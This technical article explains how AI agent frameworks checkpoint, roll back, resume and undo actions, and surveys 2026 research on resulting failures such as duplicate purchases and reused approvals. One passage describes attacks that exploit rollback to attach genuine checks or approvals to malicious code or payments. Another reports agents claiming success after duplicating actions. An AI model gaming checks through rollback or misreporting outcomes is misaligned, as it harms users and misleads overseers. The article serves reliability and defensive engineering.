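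When Hermes restores a checkpoint, it removes only the last turn of the conversation. Nous Research, which develops Hermes, intends this to make the agent's context match the restored files, but it does so only if the checkpoint comes from that turn. If the operator goes back five turns, the agent's context still includes four turns of conversation about file changes that the rollback has undone.

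A whole sandbox is the largest of these boundaries. E2B saves its files and memory together, so a program halfway through a calculation can continue from there. Saving briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its open connections, so programs inside have to reconnect. E2B also offers a filesystem-only snapshot, which is smaller and quicker to take, but every sandbox created from it has to reboot, so running programs are lost.

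### Making whole-sandbox checkpoints fast

Such a snapshot can take about a second, which is acceptable before a single risky operation. It is too slow for agents that search, which try several solutions and return to an earlier state whenever one fails. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured a self-hosted copy of E2B on such a search over software repairs. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to restore one. CubeSandbox, a similar product, took 840 and 644 milliseconds. A third method, which copied the files and repeated all earlier actions to rebuild the running programs, took 14.2 seconds per restore.

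In an average step, the agents changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox saves only what has changed. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer, and a rollback switches back to the earlier set of layers. For a running program, DeltaBox makes a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. To restore the program, it makes a new copy of the frozen one. It always restores the files before the program runs, so that the program never reads files from the wrong moment.

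Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but does not delay the agent, because DeltaBox saves while the model is computing its next action. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it restores from a second copy on disk, which takes 9.29 milliseconds. Managing state takes 1–2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39–51% with the older methods.

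DeltaBox's speed depends on keeping frozen copies in memory, and its fastest method works only for single-threaded programs. A copied program also can't safely share a live network connection with the original, so the connection to the language model has to go through a separate program. Crab, another system from 2026, reduces overhead by deciding how much to save based on the effects that the operating system can observe, according to Wu and colleagues. The operating system can detect that the booker sent encrypted data to the airline, but not that the data was an order for a flight.

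Neither DeltaBox nor Crab restores anything at the airline. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is designed to roll back such outside state too. Between tool calls, the system saves only the changes to local files and processes. In system-administration tasks, its snapshots were ten times as fast as full copies. For outside services, a program between the agent and the tool server records how to reverse each request through a compensating action rather than by restoring a copy. When the agent changes a database, for instance, this program keeps the old values of the affected rows. In tasks on servers and databases, the whole system added 1–3% to the completion time.

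Planarian can reverse only the types of request its developers have provided for, and only if the service offers a way to reverse them, so it cannot undo the purchase of a non-refundable flight. It also requires all local tools to run inside a sandbox, because otherwise it could not identify which files and processes to save.

### Five ways in which a restore can fail

Even if every part of a checkpoint comes back exactly as saved, the result can be a combination that never existed before. Wu and colleagues describe this combination formally. Let *K* be the set of components that the checkpoint covers, and let *t* be the time of the rollback. The restored configuration then has three parts:

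- the saved state *s* of each component in *K*,
- for each component outside *K*, some other state *ρ*, which may be its current state, an earlier one or a fresh start,
- the outside world *W* as it is at time *t*.

Suppose the runtime saves its record of progress at 10:00, the booker buys the flight at 10:05, and an operator rolls back at 10:20. If the checkpoint covers only the runtime, the rollback restores the record of progress from 10:00 but leaves the trip record and the airline's booking system as they were at 10:20. If the booker's machine had failed in the meantime, the trip record might instead be a blank template from before the trip began.

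Wu and colleagues compare the restored run with one that was never interrupted. A restore goes wrong if it creates a state that no uninterrupted run could have reached, or allows a next step that no uninterrupted run would have allowed. They distinguish five causes of these failures.

The checkpoint may leave out internal state that the agent needs. In one example, an agent checks a configuration file and the runtime saves the fact that the file passed. A crash then wipes the workspace, which is restored from its original template. The restored agent relies on the saved result and deploys the template's version of the file, which was never checked.

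In other cases the checkpoint covers everything it should, but its parts come from different moments. An agent might repair a security flaw and test the repaired file. If the operator then restores the conversation from after the test but the file from before the repair, the agent submits the flawed file and reports that it passed the test. This breaks the same rule as the example in which 900 euros appeared twice.

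The outside world may change between the save and the rollback. Wu and colleagues define a function Γ(*s*, *W*) that equals 1 if the assumptions in the saved state *s* hold in the outside world *W*, and 0 if they don't. It equals 1 when the runtime saves the checkpoint but may be 0 by the time of the rollback, for instance because someone on a saved list of recipients for confidential documents has left the company.

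After a rollback, the model may choose differently, so its new decision may not match the state the agent kept. For example, a traveller approves a Tuesday flight, the operator rolls the agent back, and the planner then picks Wednesday. If the approval was stored outside the recovery boundary, it may be applied to the Wednesday flight. Repeated rollbacks can also give an agent repeated attempts at passing a check. A release check that tests a random part of a program will eventually miss a defect if the agent can run it often enough.

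Finally, a rollback can erase the only record of something the agent did in an external system. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that obtains a new access key from a cloud service and fails before recording it. After the rollback, the agent obtains and manages a second key, while the first remains active and untracked.

Attackers can also exploit these failures. Wu and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph in which the attacker could influence instructions or outside services but not alter the checkpoints or the rollback software. One attack led to the release of malicious code that had apparently passed a security check, another to mail forwarding from the wrong mailbox, and the third to a second payment under a single approval. In each case the check or approval was genuine, but the rollback attached it to something it didn't cover. An operator should therefore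 repeat such checks after a rollback.

### How often restores failed

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all. In every run they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback function and looked for mismatches. To check for unpredictable replay, they repeated the later steps three times. Software agents did most of the analysis, and a manual review confirmed 98.7% of the failures those agents reported.

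| System (347 runs each) | Internal state missing | Saved parts inconsistent | Outside world changed | Replay differed | Outside effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All | 1,166 (67.2%) | 489 (28.2%) | 198 (11.4%) | 1,174 (67.7%) | 40 (2.3%) |

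The recovery boundaries explain much of this pattern. LangGraph and CrewAI save all of their own state at the same moment, which keeps it consistent, but they don't save the workspace. Hermes and Cline save the workspace but can combine it with a conversation from a different moment. CrewAI's zero for changes in the outside world is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to saving at the start of each task, but its description of the experiment has CrewAI saving after each completed task.

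Wu and colleagues used a broad criterion, counting a mismatch if the affected state could change the outcome of the task. The high percentages therefore count runs where something important no longer matched, but harm did not necessarily follow. An operator who chooses a checkpoint carefully might also do better than a random choice. However, Wu and colleagues picked 30 of these failures, tried to turn each into an attack, and succeeded every time.

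The 2.3% figure for forgotten outside effects is probably far too low for an agent like the booker. Most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or simulated households, and few had lasting effects through an outside service. An agent that mainly buys things would have many more opportunities to forget a purchase.

### Words that change their meaning

Some of the mismatches came from ordinary phrases whose meaning depended on the circumstances. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such phrases in the agents' saved state. The most common were "now" (222 occurrences), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83).

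Suppose the planner notes on Monday that the traveller "needs to fly tomorrow", and an operator restores that note on Wednesday. The text is unchanged, but "tomorrow" now means Thursday instead of Tuesday. The runtime can't detect this by comparing the restored file with the saved one, because they are identical. Wu and colleagues recommend saving concrete values, such as an exact date or the version number of a file. This is easy for notes that a program writes, but harder for a conversation, where the user and the model will keep writing "now".

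### Acting first or recording first

A developer might try to avoid forgotten purchases by choosing whether an agent saves a record of each purchase before or after making it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, of which 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources. In each test, they caused a failure between the action and the save, then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

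When the agent acted before recording the action, 90 of the 96 workflows failed because the restored agent had no record of the action and repeated it. When the agent recorded the action before taking it, 93 failed because the restored agent found the action marked as complete and skipped it, although it had never happened. The booker can therefore end up with two tickets in the first case and none in the second.

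The experiment placed every failure at the worst possible point, so these figures don't show how often agents lose or repeat purchases in normal use. They do show that changing the order of the steps only exchanges one error for another. Avoiding both requires support from the service, such as an order number that lets the airline recognise a repeated request.

### Would a larger snapshot make rollback safe?

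E2B's results support part of the case for larger snapshots. Saving files and memory together eliminated both internal failures in all 347 runs, whereas each of the other four systems had at least one in most runs. A whole-sandbox checkpoint is therefore the better choice for an operator who mainly wants to undo local work, and DeltaBox suggests that its overhead need not be an obstacle.

But E2B still had 55 runs in which the outside world had changed and 175 in which replay took a different path. Adding more memory or files to the snapshot would not have prevented either problem, because the airline keeps its records in its own systems and a model that samples its output can choose differently even from an identical state.

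A larger boundary can also make it harder to detect a ticket that still exists after a rollback. If an operator restores only the trip record, the booker's conversation still contains the flight's confirmation number, and the booker may notice that the ticket is missing from the record. If the boundary also includes the conversation, the rollback removes the number from both places. The agent's state is then consistent but contains no evidence that the traveller owns a ticket.

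Some things are therefore better left outside the recovery boundary, above all a log of what the agent has done to the outside world. Anthropic's session log, which is stored apart from the agent loop and the sandbox, could serve this purpose. Guo and colleagues similarly keep the results of earlier attempts separate from the state they restore, so that an agent that has been rolled back does not repeat a failed plan. After a rollback, the booker would first read the log and find the 900-euro flight. But if the earlier run crashed while waiting for the airline's reply, the log can show only that the booker was about to order.

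## Resuming: which finished actions may run again

If a resumed booker finds an order in the log without a reply, the outcome of that order is unknown. Suppose the booker sent the airline a 900-euro payment for the flight, and the connection dropped before the airline answered. The airline may have issued the ticket, the request may have been lost, or it may still be in a queue and take effect later. The booker can send the payment again, assume that it went through, ask for a refund, or give up.

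| The booker's choice | The payment went through | The payment disappeared | The payment is still in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it again | Two tickets, 1,800 euros | One ticket | Two tickets, 1,800 euros |
| Assume success | One ticket | No ticket, but the trip record lists one | One ticket, some time later |
| Ask for a refund | At best the money back, but no flight | Nothing to refund, and no flight | Nothing to refund yet, then an unwanted ticket |
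| Give up | A ticket that the trip record doesn't list | No flight | Later, a ticket that the trip record doesn't list |

Every choice goes wrong in at least one of these cases, and the booker can't determine which case applies. Requesting a refund, though it looks cautious, leaves the traveller without a flight even if it succeeds.

### Checking before trying again

The booker could check the airline's list of bookings first and order again only if the flight isn't there. This works if the airline has issued the ticket and only its reply went missing. But if the original order is still in a queue, it isn't on the list yet, so the booker orders again and the traveller ends up with two tickets.

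Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no better way of checking avoids this. Suppose the airline doesn't recognise repeated orders. Two situations can begin with the same dropped connection. In one, the order is lost for good, and in the other, it takes effect after a delay.

1. If the order has disappeared, the booker can get the traveller a flight only by ordering again. Suppose its strategy does so within ten minutes.
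2. If the order takes effect after fifteen minutes, everything the booker can observe in the first ten is the same as if the order had disappeared. It therefore orders again in this case too.
3. The original order then takes effect as well, and the traveller has two tickets.

A strategy that waits longer before ordering again fails in the same way if the delay is longer than the wait. If the order was lost, never ordering again leaves the traveller without a flight.

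If the airline guarantees a maximum processing time, the booker can wait that long, plus the time new bookings take to appear in the list, before it checks. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

Li also measured how agents handle missing replies, in 25,930 test runs with six simulated services and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a single request twice, because in that case the caller sees no error and has no reason to check. Li instructed the agents to do everything exactly once. In a comparison with six of the models, removing that instruction raised duplicates of delayed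 requests from 58% to 71%.

Waiting before checking came close to solving the problem only when the delay was short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a runtime that waited two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, that share rose from 34% without waiting to 67% with a five-minute wait and 84% with a one-hour wait.

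The strongest models duplicated 28% of actions on services with an up-to-date list they could check, but 13% on a service without one, because there they usually asked a person. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a traveller who read only the final message would not learn that the agent had bought a second ticket.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

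Engineers distinguish three guarantees about the effect of a request:

- **At most once:** the effect happens once or not at all. A caller gets this by sending the request once and never repeating it, provided the network doesn't duplicate it.
- **At least once:** the effect happens, but possibly several times. A caller gets this by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives.
- **Exactly once:** the effect happens, and only once. The caller has to repeat the request until it gets a confirmation, and the receiver has to ignore the repeats.

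These guarantees apply to effects, not messages. The same order may cross the network five times, as long as the airline charges the card once. Refunding a second charge doesn't restore the guarantee. Li still counts it as a duplicate because the customer had paid twice for a while.

An agent doesn't need the same guarantee for every action. Sending a reminder at least once is good enough, because a duplicate does the traveller little harm. When the agent books a non-refundable flight with an airline that doesn't recognise repeated orders, it is safer to send the order at most once, with a person looking into every order that got no reply.

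### Idempotency keys

The usual way for a service to recognise repeats is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses for every repetition of it. For the flight, this works as follows:

1. The runtime creates a key, such as `trip-381-flight`, and saves it before the booker sends anything.
2. The booker sends the order with the key.
3. The airline looks up the key and doesn't find it. It issues the ticket and stores the key and its reply together with the booking.
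4. The connection drops before the reply arrives.
5. The booker sends the same order with the same key.
6. The airline finds the key and returns the stored reply, without issuing another ticket.

The booker can safely repeat an order while the original is still in a queue, because whichever copy arrives first takes effect and the other does nothing. Li proved that repeating a request under one key until a confirmation arrives always has exactly one effect if the service carries out the request for each key at most once. The service must also keep a record of the key for as long as another copy might arrive.

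A caller might reuse a key by mistake for a different order. Stripe, a payment company, rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed. Without this rule, a hotel order that reused a flight order's key might get back the flight's confirmation.

Li's simulated services initially accepted keys for only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat, which Li considers generous compared with many real services. When the services accepted keys for all eleven, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being prompted.

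Retrying without keys can be worse than not retrying. Many client libraries, the ready-made code a program uses to contact a service, automatically repeat a failed request without reporting the failure to the model. When Li simulated such a library, the share of runs with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%.

### Durable execution

An idempotency key protects a single request, but a resumed run must also avoid repeating any step it has already finished. Durable execution does this by recording each step's result and reusing it when the program runs again. Temporal, DBOS and Microsoft's Durable Functions work this way.

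Suppose the booker's program has four steps: ask the model which flight to buy, buy it, ask the model which hotel to book, and book it. The machine fails after the engine has recorded the flight purchase. A new machine then starts the program from the beginning:

1. The program asks for a choice of flight. The engine returns the recorded choice without calling the model.
2. The program orders the flight. The engine returns the recorded confirmation without contacting the airline.
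3. The program asks for a choice of hotel. The engine has no record of this step, so it calls the model.
4. The program books the hotel, and the engine contacts the hotel.

This is replay from a record. LangChain uses "replay" differently in LangGraph, where the steps after the chosen checkpoint actually run again.

Replay from a record works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order each time. According to *Agent libOS*, the developers of Durable Functions proved that replay reproduces the intended behaviour as long as the program meets this condition. Model calls don't give the same answer each time, so they have to be recorded steps, outside the part of the program that the engine runs again.

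An operator who corrects the program before resuming it can break the condition. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that changes affecting only the steps after the end of the record cause no trouble, but other changes make the replay fail unless the developer has marked them as a new version. In the example above, the operator could safely add a seat check before the hotel booking, but adding an unmarked one before the flight purchase would make the replay fail because the record contains no such step at that point.

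Even with durable execution, an action's outcome can be unknown. If the machine fails after a purchase but before its result is recorded, the engine places the order again, as Wu and colleagues' test agents did. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, points out that Temporal guarantees only at-least-once effects for external actions and leaves the idempotency key to the developer.

The two remedies therefore work best together. If the program creates the key in a separate step, the engine records it before the booker orders anything, and a replay reuses it. The more cautious design in *Agent libOS* blocks automatic replay after an unknown outcome until a developer-registered check supplies enough evidence of what happened. If an airline has neither keys nor a maximum processing time, a person will often have to provide that evidence.

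### "Retries are safe because calls are idempotent"

Developers often rely on this argument when they let an agent restart after a failure. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The airline carries out at most one order for each key.
2. The original order carried a key.
3. The retry carries the same key.
4. The retry asks for the same flight.

If all four are true, the airline returns the original confirmation and the traveller has one ticket. If only the fourth is false, an airline that follows Stripe's rule rejects the retry, so the traveller still has only one ticket.

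Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the airline, and it is often false. Premise 2 occasionally failed in Li's tests, even when every service accepted keys. Of 56 retries whose original request had no key, 68% produced a duplicate.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because a retry in an ordinary program usually resends a stored request. A model that retries within the same conversation also nearly always keeps the key. In Li's tests with delayed requests, 432 of 434 retries reused the original key, and none of these led to a duplicate. In the other two, the model made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate.

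If the operator rolls the booker back to a checkpoint from before the order, the conversation no longer contains the order's reference number. The model then writes the request with a new number, and the airline treats it as a new order. The traveller gets a second ticket even though the airline's protection against repeats works as documented.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. A user asked the agent, Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, to send Bob 500 dollars. The agent created a reference number and made the transfer. In the failure they describe, a service that confirms receipts then returns a malformed reply, the agent crashes, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a different reference number,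 so Bob receives 1,000 dollars. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten without one did. Ten trials with one model can't show how often this happens in practice, but the contrast is clear enough to identify the restore as the cause.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the new reference number to the unpredictability of language models. Even at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always pick the most likely next word, rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. But an ordinary program that draws a random reference number after its checkpoint would also draw a different one after a restore. Making the model more predictable would therefore be an unreliable fix, and it is better to keep the key where a rollback can't erase it.

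Li suggests that the runtime assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies. The runtime could build the key from facts that survive the rollback, such as the trip number and the words "outbound flight". If the planner then chooses the Wednesday flight instead of the Tuesday one, the airline receives a key it has already seen, with different flight details, and rejects the order. This error is useful because somebody then has to decide what to do about the Tuesday ticket.

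### Problems reported in twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also looked for reports of such problems in twelve agent frameworks and products, and found at least 45, with some for every product or framework. Users of CrewAI reported that a team of agents ran twice and sent its emails again. Users of n8n, a tool for automating workflows, reported repeated charges after a retry. None of the twelve guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The problem is evidently not specific to one product, although user reports don't show how common it is, and not all of these concerned a restore.

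The proposed remedy, ACRFence, is a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. It ignores details that normally differ between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that define the action, such as the amount and the recipient.

- If the new call means the same as a recorded one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply and doesn't contact the service.
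- If it means something different, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the record, and requires an explicit request to start a new branch.
- If it would use a one-time approval again, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

This would have stopped the second transfer to Bob, and it needs no cooperation from the bank. But Zheng and colleagues did not implement it, so nobody knows how often the comparing model would be wrong. Some calls would be hard even for a person to judge. If, after the restore, the traveller asks for a second, identical ticket for a companion, ACRFence might return the first ticket's confirmation and leave the companion without a seat. ACRFence would also have no recorded reply to return if the crash came before the reply arrived.

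### What resuming should mean

Khan asked what a framework should promise when it lets developers pause, restore and resume a run, and then tested whether five frameworks keep such promises. The list has six properties:

- **Continuing from the record.** Recovery starts from the last recorded state. If the booker crashes after recording the flight, it continues with the flight in the trip record and not with an empty one.
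- **No repeated effects.** A finished action doesn't happen again within the same run. The resumed booker doesn't buy the flight a second time.
- **Honouring a new answer.** If an operator deliberately returns to an approval question and gives a different answer, the new branch follows that answer. A "no" must not lead to a purchase because the earlier answer was "yes".
- **Valid checkpoints.** The runtime refuses to save a state that breaks its own format, such as a price field that contains a word.
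- **Using an approval once.** One "yes" from the traveller permits one purchase. If the same "yes" arrives again, nothing happens.
- **Consistent recovery.** Two recoveries from identical records make the same decision about which steps to skip and which to run again.

A framework could satisfy all six by refusing to resume anything. Khan therefore also requires that a run can eventually finish.

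To check whether the properties are compatible, Khan described a simple workflow in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely, and had a program examine every state the workflow could reach. The program found no violation in a small version with 59 states or in a larger one with ten tasks and 7.4 million states. A separate computer-checked proof covers workflows of any size.

Khan then added faults to the model one at a time. When the fault made recovery restart at the first task, the program found a violation within four states, in which the workflow runs task 1, crashes, starts over and runs task 1 again. When the fault gave a fork the old result, only the property about new answers failed, so the other five don't guarantee it. These results don't show how any real framework behaves, which Khan tested separately.

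### Five frameworks, five behaviours

The framework tests used small programs without a language model, so an unpredictable model could not affect the results. They also counted each action outside the framework's saved state. The tests covered releases current in July 2026. LlamaIndex Workflows, pydantic-graph and AutoGen AgentChat are libraries for building agents, like LangGraph and CrewAI.

| Framework | Repeats finished work? | Other results |
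|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not after a pause for approval, but yes after a crash | Ignores a new answer to an old question, and saves invalid data without an error |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Not if the question and the next action are separate steps. If a step waits for an answer midway, it repeats its earlier part, as documented | Honours a new answer, and rejects data it can't save |
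| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Yes, after restoring a checkpoint | Not tested for new answers or invalid data |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | No | Can't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | No | Rejects altered saved data with an error |

Khan found that no two of the five frameworks behaved alike. Moving the booker from one framework to another may therefore change which purchases it can repeat, without warning the developer.

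LangGraph can repeat successful steps when it resumes after a crash, though according to its documentation it doesn't. Khan ran a two-task workflow that saves its progress in five operations, and killed the process after a different operation each time. In all four cases where the workflow had not yet finished, the resumed run repeated completed work.

When LangGraph resumes after a pause for approval, it reruns the step that asked the question from the beginning. A reply in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* confirms that this is intentional and that a step's code has no supported way to detect whether it is resuming. If one step buys a flight and then asks the traveller about a hotel, it will buy the flight again once the traveller answers, so the hotel question needs its own step.

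According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run continues "without re-running completed work". But in Khan's test, where the first of two methods finished and the second crashed, the first ran again after the restore. CrewAI also rebuilt its saved state from the beginning, so the final state was the same as after a run without a crash. If the first method had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, even though CrewAI's own records would have looked correct.

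The pydantic-graph result shows why the requirement to finish matters. After a crash in the middle of a step, the library repeated no actions, but only because it could not read the file it had saved and so ran nothing. After a crash between steps, it resumed correctly.

Waiting for a person's decision worked in every framework where it could be tested, namely LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and pydantic-graph. In each, the pending question survived a crash during the wait, and the approved action then happened once.

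### One approval, sixteen purchases

That last result assumes that only one process delivers the traveller's answer. Suppose the traveller clicks "approve", sees nothing happen and clicks again, and the web server passes the two clicks to different processes. If the second click arrives after the purchase is complete, LangGraph ignores it. If it arrives while the first process is still buying the ticket, both processes buy a ticket.

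Khan measured this with up to 16 processes answering the same LangGraph question at the same moment. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in every run, across ten runs on each of two databases. Across 400 runs with different numbers of processes and small differences in timing, it happened 2,628 times instead of 400. Two processes on separate machines also duplicated the action in all ten runs. The saved state showed only one approval and one continuation, so someone examining it would not notice the duplicates.

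This is another form of the lost update. Each process reads that the question is still open, performs the action, and only then makes the answer final. Any other process that reads the question before then also finds it open, so the action can be repeated for as long as the approved step takes. When Khan made this step take two seconds, processes that arrived at random within the first second all ran it. A step that calls a model or waits for an airline can easily take that long. The tests don't show how often two answers arrive so close together in practice.

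An approval can also become usable again through a rollback. If the checkpoint was saved between the traveller's approval and the purchase, the restored booker still has the approval but no record of using it. In both trials by Zheng and colleagues, a server that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one after a restore. A server that kept a list of used approvals refused it. They also cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, in which restoring a backup made a single-use access token valid again.

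The list of used approvals therefore has to stay outside the recovery boundary. Whoever maintains the list must also check an approval and mark it as used in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, two processes could both find the same approval unused.

### A duplicate or a deliberate fork?

Suppose the traveller has approved the flight and the booker has bought the ticket, and then another "yes" to the same question arrives. If it is a second delivery of the original message, the booker should do nothing. But if it comes from an operator who has gone back to the question to run the rest of the trip again as a separate branch for a second traveller, the booker should buy one more ticket.

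Khan proved that no system can correctly handle both a request for a fork and a duplicate message if the message doesn't show which one it is. The saved state, the message and the time on the clock can be identical in both cases, with only the sender's intention differing. A system with fixed rules then does the same thing in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the system buys a ticket with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* when the operator wants a fork and with probability 1 − *p* when the message is a duplicate. These probabilities add up to 1, so the system is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

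The proof resembles Li's, except that here the receiver can't tell what the caller's request is meant to do, whereas in Li's the caller can't tell whether the receiver has acted. In both cases, a label on the request solves the problem. An operator's software could set a "new branch" flag, or give each request a number that stays the same if the network delivers the request twice. A system could also avoid the problem by forbidding forks that repeat an earlier answer.

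DBOS has both kinds of label: a command that creates a branch at a chosen step and an idempotency key for messages. Khan ran the same kind of workflow on DBOS 2.27.0, which passed every test, including recovering from a crash without repeating work. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but the difference hardly matters if the traveller takes an hour to approve.

LangGraph failed to honour a new answer to a saved question because its code gives priority to the answer it recorded first. Khan first answered "yes" and then sent "no" to the same question. LangGraph stored the "no" but used the "yes" again. The same rule makes it harmless to send the same answer twice. With two Claude models in the loop, LangGraph failed to use the new answer in all 80 runs.

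LangChain might reply that developers shouldn't create a fork this way. It instructs them to modify the old checkpoint with a separate command, which creates a new branch, and LangGraph then repeats the question. Khan answers that another page of the documentation describes an old checkpoint's address as a way to create a branch. Whichever reading is right, an operator who changes a "yes" to a "no" should at least get an error message if the software will ignore the change.

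### A repair and its limits

Khan also wrote a package called REMIT, which sits between LangGraph and the database that holds its checkpoints. REMIT rejects invalid data before it is saved. When someone sends a new answer to an old checkpoint, REMIT hides the recorded answer so LangGraph uses the new one.

Stopping several processes from using the same approval took two attempts. In the first version, a process claimed the approval when LangGraph saved the answer. This failed every time because LangGraph saves the answer while the approved step is already running, so a process whose claim was rejected got an error only after it had acted. In the second version, a process claims the approval when it loads the paused run. The database accepts only one claim for each question, and every other process gets an error before the step begins. With this version, the action happened exactly once in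 all ten runs on both databases, and also when the processes were on two machines.

This protection is off by default because LangGraph loads a paused run the same way whether someone wants to resume it or only look at it. With the protection on, a status check uses up the approval unless the caller marks it as an inspection. All processes must share one database, and Khan did not test what happens when the network between them fails. Khan reports no fix for the work LangGraph repeats after a crash. The computer-checked proofs cover a model of REMIT and some of its central functions, but not the whole package.

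A claim on an approval also cannot resolve an unknown outcome. If the process that won the claim crashes just after sending the order, the claim shows that the process was allowed to buy the flight, but not whether the purchase went through.

### Changes since the tests

LangChain had fixed a similar fault before Khan's tests. According to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), replays in LangGraph 1.1.0, released in March 2026, "no longer reuse stale" answers. But Khan found that this version and every later one tested, up to 1.2.9, still ignored a new answer sent directly to an old checkpoint.

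A more relevant change came on 5 November 2026. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20 gives every question within a step its own identifier and adds an optional strict mode that refuses stale answers. An operator who answers too late can therefore get an error instead of silence. But the identifier doesn't show whether a second answer to the same question is a duplicate or a fork, so strict mode presumably treats both as errors and forks still require the separate command.

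It is also unclear whether strict mode stops two processes that answer at the same time. If LangGraph still finalizes an answer only when the approved step ends, neither answer is stale when it arrives. Khan's tests predate this version, and the release notes don't mention the problem.

Since version 1.4.6, LangChain's higher-level library, also called LangChain, can pause for separate approval of each tool call, and it rejects an invalid answer before saving it. The traveller could then approve the flight and refuse the hotel, each by its own identifier. By default, the library still pauses once for a whole batch of calls, but the company plans to change that in the next major version.

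Khan's results for the other four frameworks may be out of date, since they describe releases from July. CrewAI repeated work in every release Khan tested that had that restore feature, up to 24 July. The developers of pydantic-graph removed saving and resuming from version 2.

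## Undo: reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An operator who knows exactly which of the booker's actions took effect may still need to undo some of them. The booker may have bought a flight for the wrong week, or the traveller's meeting may have moved. If the effects lie outside the recovery boundary, the operator needs a further action to undo them. Whether one exists depends on what the agent did and what has happened since.

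### Three classes of action

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives a strict test for what a system can restore. The system must be the only one that can change the thing, and it must be able to put back the earlier state. An action is reversible if everything it changed passes this test.

An action that fails the test is compensable if a further action leads to a state that the people concerned accept as equivalent. After a full refund, the traveller's bank statement shows two payments instead of none, but for most purposes this counts as never having bought the ticket. An action is irreversible if no available action leads to such a state.

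Suppose the agent deletes a file that has a backup. The deletion is reversible if the backup is current and the file wasn't needed in the meantime. If a nightly report ran without the file and went out to forty customers, restoring the file doesn't correct the reports they received.

A 450-euro hotel booking with a 30-euro cancellation fee is compensable, provided the traveller can accept losing 30 euros. If the hotel accepts cancellations only until 18:00, the booking becomes irreversible at that time, even though the agent has taken no further action.

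Whether an email can be compensated after someone has read it depends partly on its contents. Tallam gives sent email as an example of an effect that no compensation can reverse, and this is true of an email that reveals a colleague's salary, because the reader can't be made to forget it. But if an email gives the wrong departure time, a second email can repair the mistake, provided the traveller reads it before leaving for the airport. Calls to the same tool can therefore fall into different classes, so one label for the whole tool isn't enough.

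### Idempotent, reversible and commutative

"Safe to retry" and "safe to undo" are different properties, though developers sometimes treat them as the same. Undo often also requires that two actions commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order.

| Action | Idempotent | Reversible | Commutes with another action of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the budget to 1,500 euros, after saving the old value | Yes | Yes | No |
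| Add 100 euros to the budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently delete a file that has no copy | Yes | No | Yes |

Setting the budget to 1,500 and then to 1,200 gives a different result from doing so in the reverse order, whereas two additions give the same total in either order. The table shows that none of the three properties implies another.

An action must be idempotent to be retried safely and reversible to be undone. Commutativity also matters when someone else has acted between the action and its undo. Suppose the planner raises the budget from 1,500 to 1,700 euros, and the traveller then adds another 100. Subtracting the planner's 200 leaves 1,600, which correctly preserves the traveller's increase. Restoring the old value of 1,500 would erase that increase along with the planner's.

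### Sagas

Databases can undo a transaction easily until it commits, so one way to keep a long task undoable is to delay the commit until the end. But the transaction then holds on to the data it uses, and shorter ones have to wait. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which commit one by one while other work runs in between. Each has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. The system guarantees that the saga ends in one of two ways:

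- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if every step succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the step after Tⱼ fails

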